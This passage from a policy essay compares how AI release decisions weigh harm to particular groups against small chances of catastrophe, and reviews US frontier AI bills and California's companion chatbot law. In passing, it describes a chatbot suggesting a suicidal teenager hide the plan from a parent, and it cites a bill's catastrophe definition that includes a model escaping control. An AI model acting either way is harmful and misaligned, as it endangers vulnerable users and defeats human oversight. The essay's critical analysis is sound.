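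The result also depends on which existing tools the baseline includes. If developers may include earlier AI models, ten releases that each increase some harm by 10% will together multiply it by about 2.6, though none adds much on its own. The July bill avoids this by counting only information available from "a source other than a foundation model", where "foundation model" covers general-purpose AI models.

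Chatbots also do more than supply information. A suicidal teenager can find methods on a website, but a chatbot can reply to each message, remember last week's conversation and suggest hiding the plan from a parent. An exclusion for publicly available information should not cover the effects of these interactions.

Companies sometimes extend the argument to competitors, saying that if they do not release a model, users will go to a rival with a worse one. When this is true, release may protect people. But every company can make the same argument about the others. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, subject to conditions that included publicly acknowledging the change. A regulator can remove that excuse by setting minimum requirements for all companies.

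### A known loss and a small chance of catastrophe

Company frameworks deal mostly with unlikely disasters, whereas the group harms in medicine and on the roads happen regularly to a few people. These two kinds of harm can cause the same number of expected deaths and still call for different arguments. Suppose one model will contribute to 100 deaths in a group of 100,000. Another has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people chosen at random from the world's 8 billion, which is also 100 expected deaths.

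Someone who wants to minimise expected harm would treat the two models alike. An ex ante contractualist would object more strongly to the first, because it exposes each member of the group to a 1-in-1,000 risk of death, while the second exposes each person in the world to a 1-in-80-million risk. If the second model's disaster would instead kill everyone, it would cause 800,000 expected deaths, or 8,000 times as many as the first. But each person's risk would be 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the risk to each member of the group, so the contractualist would still object more strongly to the first model. This is a serious weakness in relying on individual complaints alone, and it is greater for anyone who also counts the future generations who would never live.

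| Argument | Known loss to a group | Small chance of catastrophe for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise expected harm | Applies, and testers can estimate the harm | Applies, but the probability is largely guesswork |
| Justify the risk to each person | Strong, because the risk is concentrated | Weaker, because the risk to each person is small |
| Object to inequality | Applies | Applies mainly to people who get no benefit from AI |
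| Leave out the people at risk | Works if the developer can identify them | Fails, though vetting can keep out some who would misuse the model |
| Release in stages and repair faults | Works if someone measures the harm | Fails if the first serious accident is the catastrophe |
| Compensate the losers | Possible for survivors | Of little use |

A developer therefore needs two separate tests, one for whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as by helping someone build a weapon, and one for whether it is safe for particular groups, such as people with psychosis. A model can pass either test and fail the other. The two kinds of failure also justify different delays. A small probability of killing millions can justify withholding a model that would help every group, while a loss to one group is often a reason to change or restrict a single function.

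### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals on frontier models that were before the US Congress in early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Conditions on release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government could block a dangerous model |
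| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The developer would need approval first |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The model would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block it |

Hashim and colleagues note that MONITOR would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. They consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

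The original FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, shows how little such a law might do for a group. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve help with a weapon, certain crimes or cyberattacks by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. If a chatbot contributed to one suicide a week for a year, the 52 deaths would not meet this definition because each would be a separate incident.

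Under the July bill, a level of risk was also acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This is the total-harm position with most ordinary harms left out, since the bill's wording does not require anyone to subtract a particular group's losses from the benefits. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) mentions only one group, minors, and only to preserve other laws that protect them. Developers would have had to publish a report on each new model's capabilities, intended uses and risk assessments, but the summary does not list results by group among the report's required contents.

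The sponsors of SAFE AI have also concentrated on dangers to the public as a whole. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs spoke of threats to public safety, critical infrastructure and national security. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This could help a business whose systems an AI agent breaks into, but it would be less likely to help a woman shown in a fake image, since the model would have done what its user intended.

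Some campaigners treat the two kinds of harm as separate subjects. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Common Sense Media and others in urging Senate leaders to pass binding standards for advanced AI. Their letter called these standards a necessary foundation and listed further safety rules for children's chatbots among other measures that deserved attention. The division is reasonable, because a regulator who looks for weapons risks needs different skills from one who studies teenagers in distress. But Congress might pass the standards for advanced AI and never get to the chatbot rules.

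States may fill part of that gap. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, and Jacobs called SAFE AI "a floor – not a ceiling". California's law on companion chatbots has been in force since January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.
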